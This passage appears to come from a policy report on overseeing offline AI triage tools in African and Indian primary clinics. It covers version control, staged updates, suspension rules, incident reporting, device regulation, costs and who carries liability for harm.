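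For everything else, the nurse needs a paper guideline within reach, marked with its print date. Printing it is cheap, but keeping staff able to use it takes time. Nurses who trained with the tablet may never have worked from the chart booklet, and staff who had only paper often skipped danger signs. Working from paper one morning a month would maintain their skills and show the supervisor whether the clinic could cope if the tool were suspended.

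### Signed files, carried by hand

Ren ships MAM-AI's guidelines as a numbered bundle, v0.3.0, with a checksum for each document. Like the hash that identifies a frozen version, a checksum is computed from the file's contents, so it changes if "5 mg" becomes "50 mg". Each passage also has an identifier computed from its text, so a reviewer can trace a bad answer to the exact wording the model received.

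A checksum cannot prove who made a file, because anyone who alters the file can compute a new checksum. The developers therefore need to sign each file with a secret key, and the tablet should refuse files without a valid signature. Old files still carry valid signatures, so the tablet must also refuse any file with a lower version number than the one installed. To return to an earlier version, the programme has to reissue it under a higher number. Somebody has to guard the key, and a district can't make an urgent correction while the key holder is away.

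Neither measure shows that the content is right, and the checksums confirm only that it arrived intact. Ren found 16 cases in which two passages in MAM-AI's bundle conflict. In one, a source advises repeating emergency contraception if the patient vomits within three hours of taking it, while WHO sets the limit at two hours.

Supervisors can carry updates on a USB stick or memory card, as MAM-AI's installation allows. Its files total about 4.3 GB, but the guideline store is only 275 MB, so supervisors could carry a correction to the guidelines separately. Okenla and colleagues designed HelpMum's assistant so that a new clinical package does not alter stored conversations. They also excluded time-sensitive information from the package, which should make it safer to use as it ages.

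The main burden of updating the tool is travel time. One team that reaches two clinics a day needs ten weeks to update 100 clinics, and the programme runs at least two versions of the tool throughout.

### A register of what each tablet runs

The programme can find the clinics with a faulty version only if it knows which version each tablet has. CommCare, a platform for health workers' mobile apps, has a report that lists each worker's app version, last submission and last synchronisation, according to its maker, Dimagi. The ALMANACH tool in Somalia runs on CommCare, according to *Impact of digital clinical decision support on quality of care*. Programmes have also adapted ALMANACH for Nigeria and Afghanistan, so a mistake in a branch they share might need correcting in several national versions.

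The report shows the version from the device's last contact with the server. Dimagi warns that it still displays the old version if a worker has updated since then. A register entry for an offline clinic should therefore read "version 7, seen on 3 March" instead of "version 7". Nurses could add the version code from the screen to their weekly text message, which would keep the register current without a data connection. Spare tablets need entries too, because a nurse whose tablet breaks may switch to an old one.

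Even an accurate register of models and prompts can miss an error, as the AI Consult trial showed. Agweyu and colleagues kept the prompt under version control and specified the model release and its settings. A configuration error still briefly showed the tool's advice to some officers in the comparison group, causing 45 protocol violations before the team corrected it. A register would probably not have revealed this error, because it affected who could see the tool.

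Offline tools could fail in the same way. A tablet might display its advice during a silent run, use the dry-season setting in the rains, or keep working in a clinic under suspension. The version code should cover every setting, and the log should record whether advice appeared on the screen, so that the programme can compare the logs with a list of what each clinic should have. The Kenyan team had a connected system and corrected its error promptly, but a programme that visits clinics quarterly might need three months.

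### What to retest after a change

| What changed | What could go wrong | Retest before release |
|---|---|---|
| Model, or its compression | New errors of any kind | All desk tests, then the silent-run records |
| Prompt | More refusals, or more confident mistakes | All desk tests in every language, then the silent-run records |
| Guideline file | Contradictory or outdated passages | All desk tests; a clinician reads each changed passage |
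| Rule or threshold | A misread guideline | Every combination of danger-sign answers; past records |
| Handset or operating system | Garbled, slow or missing answers | Danger-sign cases and the longest notes on that device |

A small change can have large effects. With a third set of instructions, MAM-AI's model gave no dangerous answers, but the similar model that Ren had rejected gave 15. Testing only the part that changed can also mislead. When Ren replaced the component that searches the guidelines, it found 40% of the relevant passages for the Kenyan cases, up from 27%, but the answers still contained only about 13% of the key facts. A new phone runs the same model file, but its chip does the arithmetic differently. Ren notes that the fast mode reportedly fails without warning on Mali graphics chips, which are common in phones without Qualcomm processors, and that the app then falls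 back to the slower main processor.

Rules are easier to retest. For example, IMCI's five general danger signs and eight symptom-specific ones make 13 yes-or-no questions, and a computer can check all 8,192 combinations of answers. *A Mobile Clinical Decision Support System for High-Risk Pregnant Women* describes two checks of a rule-based tool in India. A senior clinician independent of the developers gave recommendations for 200 cases, and the tool's recommendations matched in every case. The team then compared the tool with a separately coded version on 10,000 randomly generated patients.

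Independent checks matter because developers tend to repeat their own misreadings. Ahmed wrote both the rules and the tests for the fluid calculator, so the tests could not expose a misunderstanding present in both. Ahmed found the error only by comparing the whole guideline with the software's logic.

Repeating a silent run with 20,000 children for every new model would cost too much. The programme can instead keep the entries and outcomes from the first run and test each new version on them. It should reject any version that does worse than the previous one on the 203 severe cases. Developers must never tune the tool on these records. The records will become less useful as diseases change or as new versions ask questions that the first run didn't include.

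### Releasing a version in stages

Beynon and colleagues planned a careful order for the rule-based algorithm in the TIMCI project. Once the ministry had approved it, the team would test it on written cases, pilot it with health workers, review their feedback with the ministry and only then release it. Updates need a shorter form of the same process. For a programme with 100 clinics, it might look like this:

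| Stage | Clinics | Duration | Children seen | Severely ill, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 month | 1,180 | 12 |
| Second | 20 | 2 months | 9,440 | 94 |
| Third | All 100 | Until the next version | 23,600 a month | 236 a month |

The programme should move to the next stage only if it can confirm all of the following:

- Every tablet shows the right version code and settings.
- Every recorded danger sign produced advice to refer.
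- The share of children referred is close to that in clinics with the old version, or reviewers can explain the difference.
- No serious report is still open.
- At least 90% of the daily paper tallies have arrived.

These stages catch crashes, failed installations and sudden jumps in referrals, but they are poor at detecting when the tool misses severely ill children. If the new version misses 20% of these children and the old one missed 10%, there would be about one extra missed child in the first stage and about nine in the second. The programme would probably hear of only some of them.

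The first stage of an update should include at least one clinic with no signal, because updates are most likely to fail in places that are hard to reach. The Rwandan trial of ePOCT+ started in three blocks of 10 to 12 health centres, but Kulinkina and colleagues had left out four of the 38 eligible centres because they were difficult to reach. Releasing an update in stages delays urgent corrections, so if the old version is dangerous, clinics should switch its model off at once and use the fixed rules and the paper chart until the new version arrives.

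### Suspension rules written in advance

People who have built or paid for a tool will find reasons to wait when someone raises an alarm. After a child's death, others may want to stop using it before anyone has read the record. Written rules for suspending the tool protect against both delay and haste, which is especially important in a routine programme because, unlike the AI Consult trial, it may have no safety board on call.

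| Trigger | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A serious report, or two severely ill children whom one clinic sent home on the tool's advice within a month | Two clinicians review the cases | Three working days |
| The reviewers find the advice wrong, or miss their deadline | That clinic stops using the model | Same day |
| Another device repeats the error, a second clinic has it, or nobody knows the cause after a week | Every clinic with that version stops using the model | Same day by phone or radio, otherwise by visit |
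| A recorded danger sign produced no advice to refer | Every clinic with that version stops using the tool, including its rules | Same day by phone or radio, otherwise by visit |

If the tool misses 10% of severely ill children, two misses at the same clinic would occur by chance two or three times a month across 100 clinics. This trigger therefore leads to a review rather than an immediate stop.

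A hypothetical case shows the steps:

1. **Alarm.** On Monday the district hospital reports two children with severe pneumonia. The same clinic had sent both home the week before on the tablet's advice.
2. **Case review.** On Wednesday two clinicians read the findings without seeing the advice. Both children had fast breathing and no oxygen reading, and both needed referral. The clinic's oximeter had broken ten days earlier.
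3. **Clinic-level stop.** That afternoon the nurse switches the model off and returns to the paper chart. She also starts tracing other children she sent home without an oxygen reading.
4. **Full stop.** On Thursday a technician enters the same findings on an office tablet. The current version advises home care, but the previous one advises referral, because the latest update treats a blank oxygen reading as normal. The register lists 62 clinics with the update. The district reaches 50 by phone and sends supervisors to the other 12.

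If the office tablet had advised referral, the fault would probably have been in the clinic's own device or files, and the suspension would have applied only to that clinic unless a second one reported the same error.

Stopping the tool completely also harms patients. At the referral rates in the earlier illustration, 62 clinics without a sound tool would refer about 51 fewer severely ill children a month. Once the team understands a narrow fault like this one, issuing a notice to refer every child without an oxygen reading may be safer than keeping the whole model off. Before replacing the notice with a corrected version of the model, the team should add the two cases to its tests, repeat the retests and go through the stages again.

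### A two-minute incident report

Nurses will notice some faults before any hospital does, but few will fill in a long form between patients. A "report a problem" button can attach the record number, version, findings and advice automatically. The nurse then answers four questions:

1. Where is the child now? (Here, referred, at home, died, not known.)
2. What happened? (The advice looked wrong, the app failed, the child got worse later, something else.)
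3. Did anyone act on the advice?
4. What else should we know? (One sentence or a short voice message.)

Paper cards with the same questions are for days when the tablet has failed. If the tablet cannot connect, the nurse texts the record number from the nearest place with a signal. In the AI Consult trial, investigators had to report serious events to the safety board within 48 hours of learning of them and send details within five working days. A district could adopt the same deadlines for its own reports, in addition to any set by law. Someone should also phone the nurse back, since people who never hear what happened to their reports tend to stop sending them.

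Voluntary reports will miss most of the harm. Suppose the tool misses 24 severely ill children a month across 100 clinics. If nurses hear what happened to 20% of them, connect half of those cases with the tool and report 30% of the cases they connect, the programme will receive less than one report a month on average, and none in about half of all months.

There is little direct evidence on incident reporting in low-income clinics, but the Rwandan community health workers' undercount of treatment failures and the almost entirely thumbs-up ratings at Penda's clinics in Kenya suggest that problems go unreported. The Rwandan workers missed failures even though they had been sent to check on the children, so voluntary reports would probably miss more. To find serious events in their trial, Agweyu and colleagues later relied on follow-up by research assistants from outside Penda, backed by record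 reviews.

A low number of reports is not evidence that the tool is safe. Reports are most useful for faults a nurse can see on the screen, such as a frozen app or an absurd dose. If a clinic has sent no reports for six months, the supervisor should ask why at the next visit.

### Withdrawing the tool for good

A programme may also stop using a tool because money runs out, a better tool becomes available or the developers move on. Ahmed recommends that every tool have a named maintainer responsible for correction notices. If nobody holds that role, the ministry should withdraw the tool even when no one has found a fault, because nobody would correct one found later.

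Supervisors should copy each tablet's unsent records before deleting the app, then mark the tablet as cleared in the register. CommCare's report shows how many forms were still on a device at its last contact. Clinics also need current paper charts and some practice with them before the last visit. Any tablet that supervisors cannot find will keep running the model until its expiry date, or indefinitely if the developers did not set one.

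## Who approves the tool, pays for oversight and answers for harm

Somebody needs the legal duty, the authority and the money to find missed children, visit clinics and withdraw a faulty version of the tool. Rwanda, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and India all treat some medical software as a medical device, and their regulators place most duties on the maker. But the maker of an offline triage tool is often a research project with an end date.

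### When triage software counts as a medical device

Rwanda, Kenya and South Africa draw on guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, and India uses a nearly identical scheme. Regulators consider how dangerous the patient's condition is and how directly the software shapes care. Software can "treat or diagnose", "drive" clinical management or "inform" it.

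CDSCO, India's drug and device regulator, places triage in its "drive" category in the *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026). A tool that sorts children with possible severe malaria would therefore fall into Class C, the second highest of four classes. A tool for less dangerous conditions would normally be Class B, but CDSCO may raise the class if people without clinical training use the software without specialist support, which could affect tools that village health workers use.

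| | Rwanda | South Africa | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely class for urgent triage | III of IV | C or D, the two highest | C, the second highest |
| Evidence before use | Validation on independent data from representative patients | Technical and clinical evidence, plus approval elsewhere | Technical and clinical evidence; local tests can supplement foreign data |
| Changes to the algorithm | Prior approval | Notice to the regulator; major updates probably need review | Approval if they affect safety, effectiveness or intended use |
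| After approval | Quarterly stability reports for machine learning; serious events within 10 days | Performance monitoring and incident reports | Monitoring for drift and false outputs; unexpected serious events within 15 days |

The Rwandan entries come from Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025), which took effect in December 2025. The document still has a placeholder for its reference number, but Rwanda FDA includes it in its July list, *Published stakeholder documents* (2026). CDSCO describes its own document as public information without legal force, and the binding text is India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017.

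South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, explained in *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that it had not yet started registering individual medical devices. Instead, companies themselves need a licence and must list the devices they make or import. Spotlight's *Medical devices aren’t regulated in SA, but that is set to change* (2025) reports that SAHPRA will phase in registration, starting with high-risk products.

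In Nigeria, nobody may make, import, sell or use a medical device without registering it, according to NAFDAC's *Guidelines for Registration of Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) in Nigeria* (2024). Because the rule covers use as well as sale, a charity that gives clinics a triage tool would probably need to register it.

Sources disagree about whether Kenya's rules are final. The Star (2026) reported in April that the Pharmacy and Poisons Board had published a guideline requiring makers to prove that their software is safe and accurate, and to keep monitoring it. The board also wants developers to train AI on Kenyan data, store patients' data in Kenya and not share it with third parties. But *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called the guidance a draft, and *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in May that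 the board was still drafting rules. Developers should ask the board which requirements already apply.

WHO's January 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which include today's main chatbots, has no legal force. It recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve such models for health care, and that models in large-scale use undergo independent audits after release.

### Where the rules fit offline tools badly

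Rwanda FDA expects makers of machine-learning software to compare measures such as predictive values with the original validation results. A maker that doesn't follow up the children the tool sent home could fill a quarterly report with figures on the few who reached hospital. The regulator should therefore ask makers for the share of patients whose outcomes they know.

The need for approval can also delay urgent corrections. If an update treats a missing oxygen reading as normal, for example, correcting the fault changes the clinical algorithm, so in Rwanda the maker would need approval before releasing the correction. Rwanda FDA requires makers to plan for a return to an earlier stable version. For an offline tool, that plan should also cover the fallback to fixed rules and paper while the regulator reviews the correction. Neither Rwanda FDA nor SAHPRA sets a deadline for getting a correction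 to a device that never connects.

SAHPRA does not regard a general-purpose language model as a medical device, but the model becomes one when somebody adapts it to a medical purpose, for instance by writing an instruction prompt. A small charity that writes a triage prompt for a free model could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties. It would have to document a model whose training data it may never have seen, and SAHPRA knows of no supplier that has managed this. Manufacturers that cannot meet a standard requirement may ask SAHPRA whether it will accept the best available information instead.

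### The exemption for advice that a clinician can review

Some countries exempt software from medical device regulation if a clinician can check the reasons for its advice. The US exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the National Law Review's summary of the Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 guidance, software will probably be exempt if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands and gives reasons clear enough for a clinician to evaluate. Software is likely to be regulated if it gives time-critical directives, interprets images or signals, or does not show its logic.

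An offline triage tool fits this exemption poorly. A rule-based algorithm can display the rule behind its advice, so it could meet the requirement for clear reasoning. But "refer urgently" is a time-critical directive, which counts against the tool. The exemption is also meant for tools whose users can judge the advice, and even Kenya's clinical officers often failed to do that.

The exemption could also encourage worse design. A maker who wants to avoid regulation could replace "refer urgently" with "consider referral" and add a notice that the health worker makes the final decision. The software would be just as likely to miss a sick child, and its correct warnings would be weaker.

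India's approach suits these clinics better, because a lack of specialist support can raise the software's risk class. CDSCO, the Indian regulator, also considers whether the illness progresses too quickly for the user to reflect on the output. SAHPRA, the South African regulator, lists decision support for health professionals among its examples of AI devices. In Rwanda and India, software that only informs a decision gets a lower category but still counts as a device.

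The American exemption can cause trouble abroad. For Class C and D devices, SAHPRA asks for approval from one of six foreign jurisdictions or prequalification by WHO. A tool exempt in the United States has no American approval to show, and a Ugandan team that built a tool for Ugandan clinics may have no reason to seek approval in any of the six. Rwanda FDA uses foreign approval to shorten its own review but still requires proof that the tool is relevant to local public health. Rwanda's approach is better, since an American or European review will rarely include children with severe malaria.

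### Who carries each duty

| Duty | Who is best placed | What can happen when the project ends |
|---|---|---|
| Register the tool, correct faults, report harm to the regulator | Maker | The research team disbands and nobody maintains the software |
| Set the error limit, suspend or withdraw the tool | Ministry | Officials have the authority but no longer receive the data |
| Visit clinics and trace missed children | District team | Money for fuel and callers runs out |
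| Pay for these tasks | Funder at first, then ministry | The grant covered only the pilot |
| Examine patients, report problems | Clinic | Staff keep using the tablet without support |

The situation in the last row is the most dangerous, because an offline tool keeps working after everyone has left. A trial's safety board and insurance may end when the trial does, as the follow-up calls did in Rwanda. Rwanda FDA requires trial sponsors to insure participants locally, but it does not list insurance among the documents for registering a finished product.

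PATH describes similar gaps in pilots of language models. In Rwanda, it was unclear who was accountable when a model's advice conflicted with the national referral protocol. In Nigeria, the records of a telephone advice service for community health workers were stored on cloud systems managed by outside partners, and this led to a debate over who controlled the data. The workers used the service effectively only after structured training and with continuous supervision, both of which cost money for as long as the service runs.

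PATH concludes that ministries, universities and regulators in these countries should lead the design, testing and governance of such tools. A ministry could then match a tool's advice to its own protocols and keep the tool running after a donor leaves. PATH has a stake in the subject, since it conducts the Rwandan silent run and convenes developers with Gates Foundation support. It acknowledges that many ministries and regulators lack the technical capacity to evaluate AI. A ministry that owns a tool also has reasons to defend it, so the regulator and the clinicians who review missed cases should not report to the programme's managers.

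Before a trial starts, its partners should sign a handover agreement. It should name who will hold the registration, the patient records and the key for signing updates, and which budget will pay for supervision from the day the grant ends. If no budget exists, the tool should be set to expire when the grant ends.

### What oversight costs

The best published cost figures are for pulse oximeters and rule-based algorithms. *Costs of testing sick children in primary care with pulse oximetry* (Horton, Adombi and colleagues, 2025) reports costs from the four countries of the TIMCI project. The net cost of an oximeter with an algorithm ranged from $16.62 per 100 children in Kenyan health centres to $70.51 in Tanzanian dispensaries, except in Senegal's small health posts, where it was $385.45. Much of the variation came from the type of training, the number of sick children at each facility, and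 changes in the use of antibiotics, tests and hospitals. Online training in India added about $27 a year per facility, while on-site training in Kenyan dispensaries added about $331.

These figures leave out two costs that matter for oversight. One is developing and deploying the algorithm, a one-time expense of about $80,400 per country that would become negligible per child in a ten-year national programme. The other is supervision, which was hard to cost separately because the project had merged it with existing visits. The researchers did not calculate cost-effectiveness because severe complications had not fallen.

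Nobody appears to have published the cost of overseeing an offline AI triage tool. The following yearly budget for 100 clinics uses assumed prices and the staffing from earlier examples:

| Task | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly visits | 400 journeys at $60 | $24,000 |
| Follow-up calls | 3 callers at $400 a month | $14,400 |
| Review of missed cases | 1 clinician at $1,500 a month | $18,000 |
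| Versions, register and repairs | 1 technician at $1,000 a month | $12,000 |
| Total | | $68,400 |

This is $684 per clinic, or about $24 per 100 children if each clinic sees 236 children a month. Monthly visits would raise the cost per 100 children to about $41. The software can be much cheaper. PATH reports that each call to the cloud model at Penda Health's Kenyan clinics cost less than one cent, so one call per child would cost under $1 per 100 children. An offline model has no such charge, but a funder who compares tools by software price will overlook most of the expense.

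Small programmes pay far more per child. With ten clinics, the clinician and technician alone would cost about $106 per 100 children. Programmes in the same country could share these two posts, which is a practical argument for national oversight. These costs are small compared with the pilots' budgets. Horizon 1000, for example, has about $50,000 for each clinic it aims to reach.

### Approving first, using under conditions or building the system first

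Supporters of strict approval argue that one faulty tool can do hidden harm across many clinics. Alamoudi and colleagues, writing about British general practice, add that a tool's performance can decline without version control, audit logs and periodic revalidation. On this view, a country that cannot yet monitor a tool should not approve it.

The opposing argument is that children also die while officials review a tool. Rwanda FDA allows nine months to process a new application. If a tool raised referrals of severely ill children from 50% to 85%, as in the earlier illustration, a nine-month wait in 100 clinics that together see 236 such children a month would mean about 740 fewer referrals. At that illustration's death rates, the wait would lead to about seven more deaths if 20% of referred children reach hospital, and about 30 if 80% do.

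The argument holds only if the tool works well. If it lowered referrals from 50 to 40 of every 100 severely ill children, nine months of use would cause between two and nine deaths. Nobody has the evidence to tell whether an on-device language model would improve referrals or reduce them.

Supervised, conditional use of a triage tool can reduce the harm caused by waiting while producing evidence about the tool. Rwanda already has a separate application for clinical trials, which requires ethics approval, consent forms in three languages and insurance. The conditions should include named clinics, active follow-up and an end date. The main danger is that a temporary pilot becomes permanent because no official wants to take away a tool that staff like. An expiry date in the software would force officials to decide whether to continue the pilot.

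A third group wants governments to build the underlying systems before anyone expands the use of AI. In *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI*, Nkosi (2026) reports on a meeting that two non-profits, Living Goods and CARE, held during the 2026 World Health Assembly. The non-profits argued that donors often pay for pilots but not for maintenance, training and governance, and that in many places better supervision, reliable medicine supplies and investment in staff would achieve more than AI. Nkosi also cites an assessment of digital health in 32 African countries that found the workforce was the weakest area.

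The TIMCI results support this third view, since identifying more sick children did little good when few reached a hospital. However, good data systems can take many years to build, and a trial can show which parts are missing. It makes most sense to test AI tools in a few clinics now and expand only when the ministry has a budget for supervision and a regulator that can read the reports.

*Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tests before expansion. The tool should help clinicians with their hardest decisions, include patients whom fragmented records overlook, work under routine conditions, allow people to trace and correct its decisions, and protect health workers. Failing any of these tests should slow expansion. Two of the four authors work for the Gates Foundation, which co-funds Horizon 1000, so that programme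 would be a good place to apply the tests.

### What the family should know

In a trial, the mother of the feverish two-year-old signs a consent form, but in routine care she may never learn that software influenced the decision to send her child home. She has two separate choices, one about the use of the tool in her child's care and one about what happens to the record. The nurse could explain in a few sentences that the tablet advises, the nurse decides, and a copy of the record will leave the clinic without the child's name. The mother can refuse the tool only if the nurse can work from the paper chart.

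If a child dies, the family will need to know what the tablet advised and which software version it was running. The maker and the ministry hold that information, and both may have reasons to withhold it. The nurse should therefore write the advice and version code in the child's health book, and an independent body should keep a copy of the logs.

Device regulators mainly govern the maker's duties to the state. Whether a family gets compensation depends on each country's laws on negligence, product liability and insurance. A claim would be hard to prove anywhere, because the family would have to show that the advice was wrong and that a referral would have saved the child. Where only one referred child in five reaches a hospital, the maker could argue that the child would probably have died anyway. A compensation fund that pays without proof of fault would avoid this problem, and the handover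 agreement could require the funder and maker to contribute to it.

### When the nurse takes the blame

A nurse who follows wrong advice from the tool may be asked why she did not use her own judgement, and if she overrules correct advice, the log will show that she ignored a warning. Brey and colleagues warn that introducing AI without training, supervision and clear accountability can shift liability onto staff who are already under strain. Nurses need to know in advance whether their employer expects them to follow the tablet or the national guideline when the two disagree.

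Responsibility should go to whoever could have prevented the error:

| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The nurse entered the findings correctly and the tool gave wrong advice | Maker |
| The clinic still had a version that the ministry had withdrawn | Ministry or programme |
| The nurse had no working oximeter, and nobody replaced it | Clinic's managers and district |
| The nurse recorded "no convulsions" without asking | Nurse, and the supervisor if this was common |
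| The nurse overruled a referral without giving a reason | Nurse |

The ministry could promise in writing to defend any nurse who examined the child, recorded the findings honestly and followed either the tool or the national guideline. This protection may give nurses less reason to question the tool, but fear of punishment for overruling it would discourage them more. The promise should therefore also cover nurses who overrule the tool and record a clinical reason. It should not cover invented findings, although poor staffing is partly to blame when a nurse who sees 70 patients a day skips a question.
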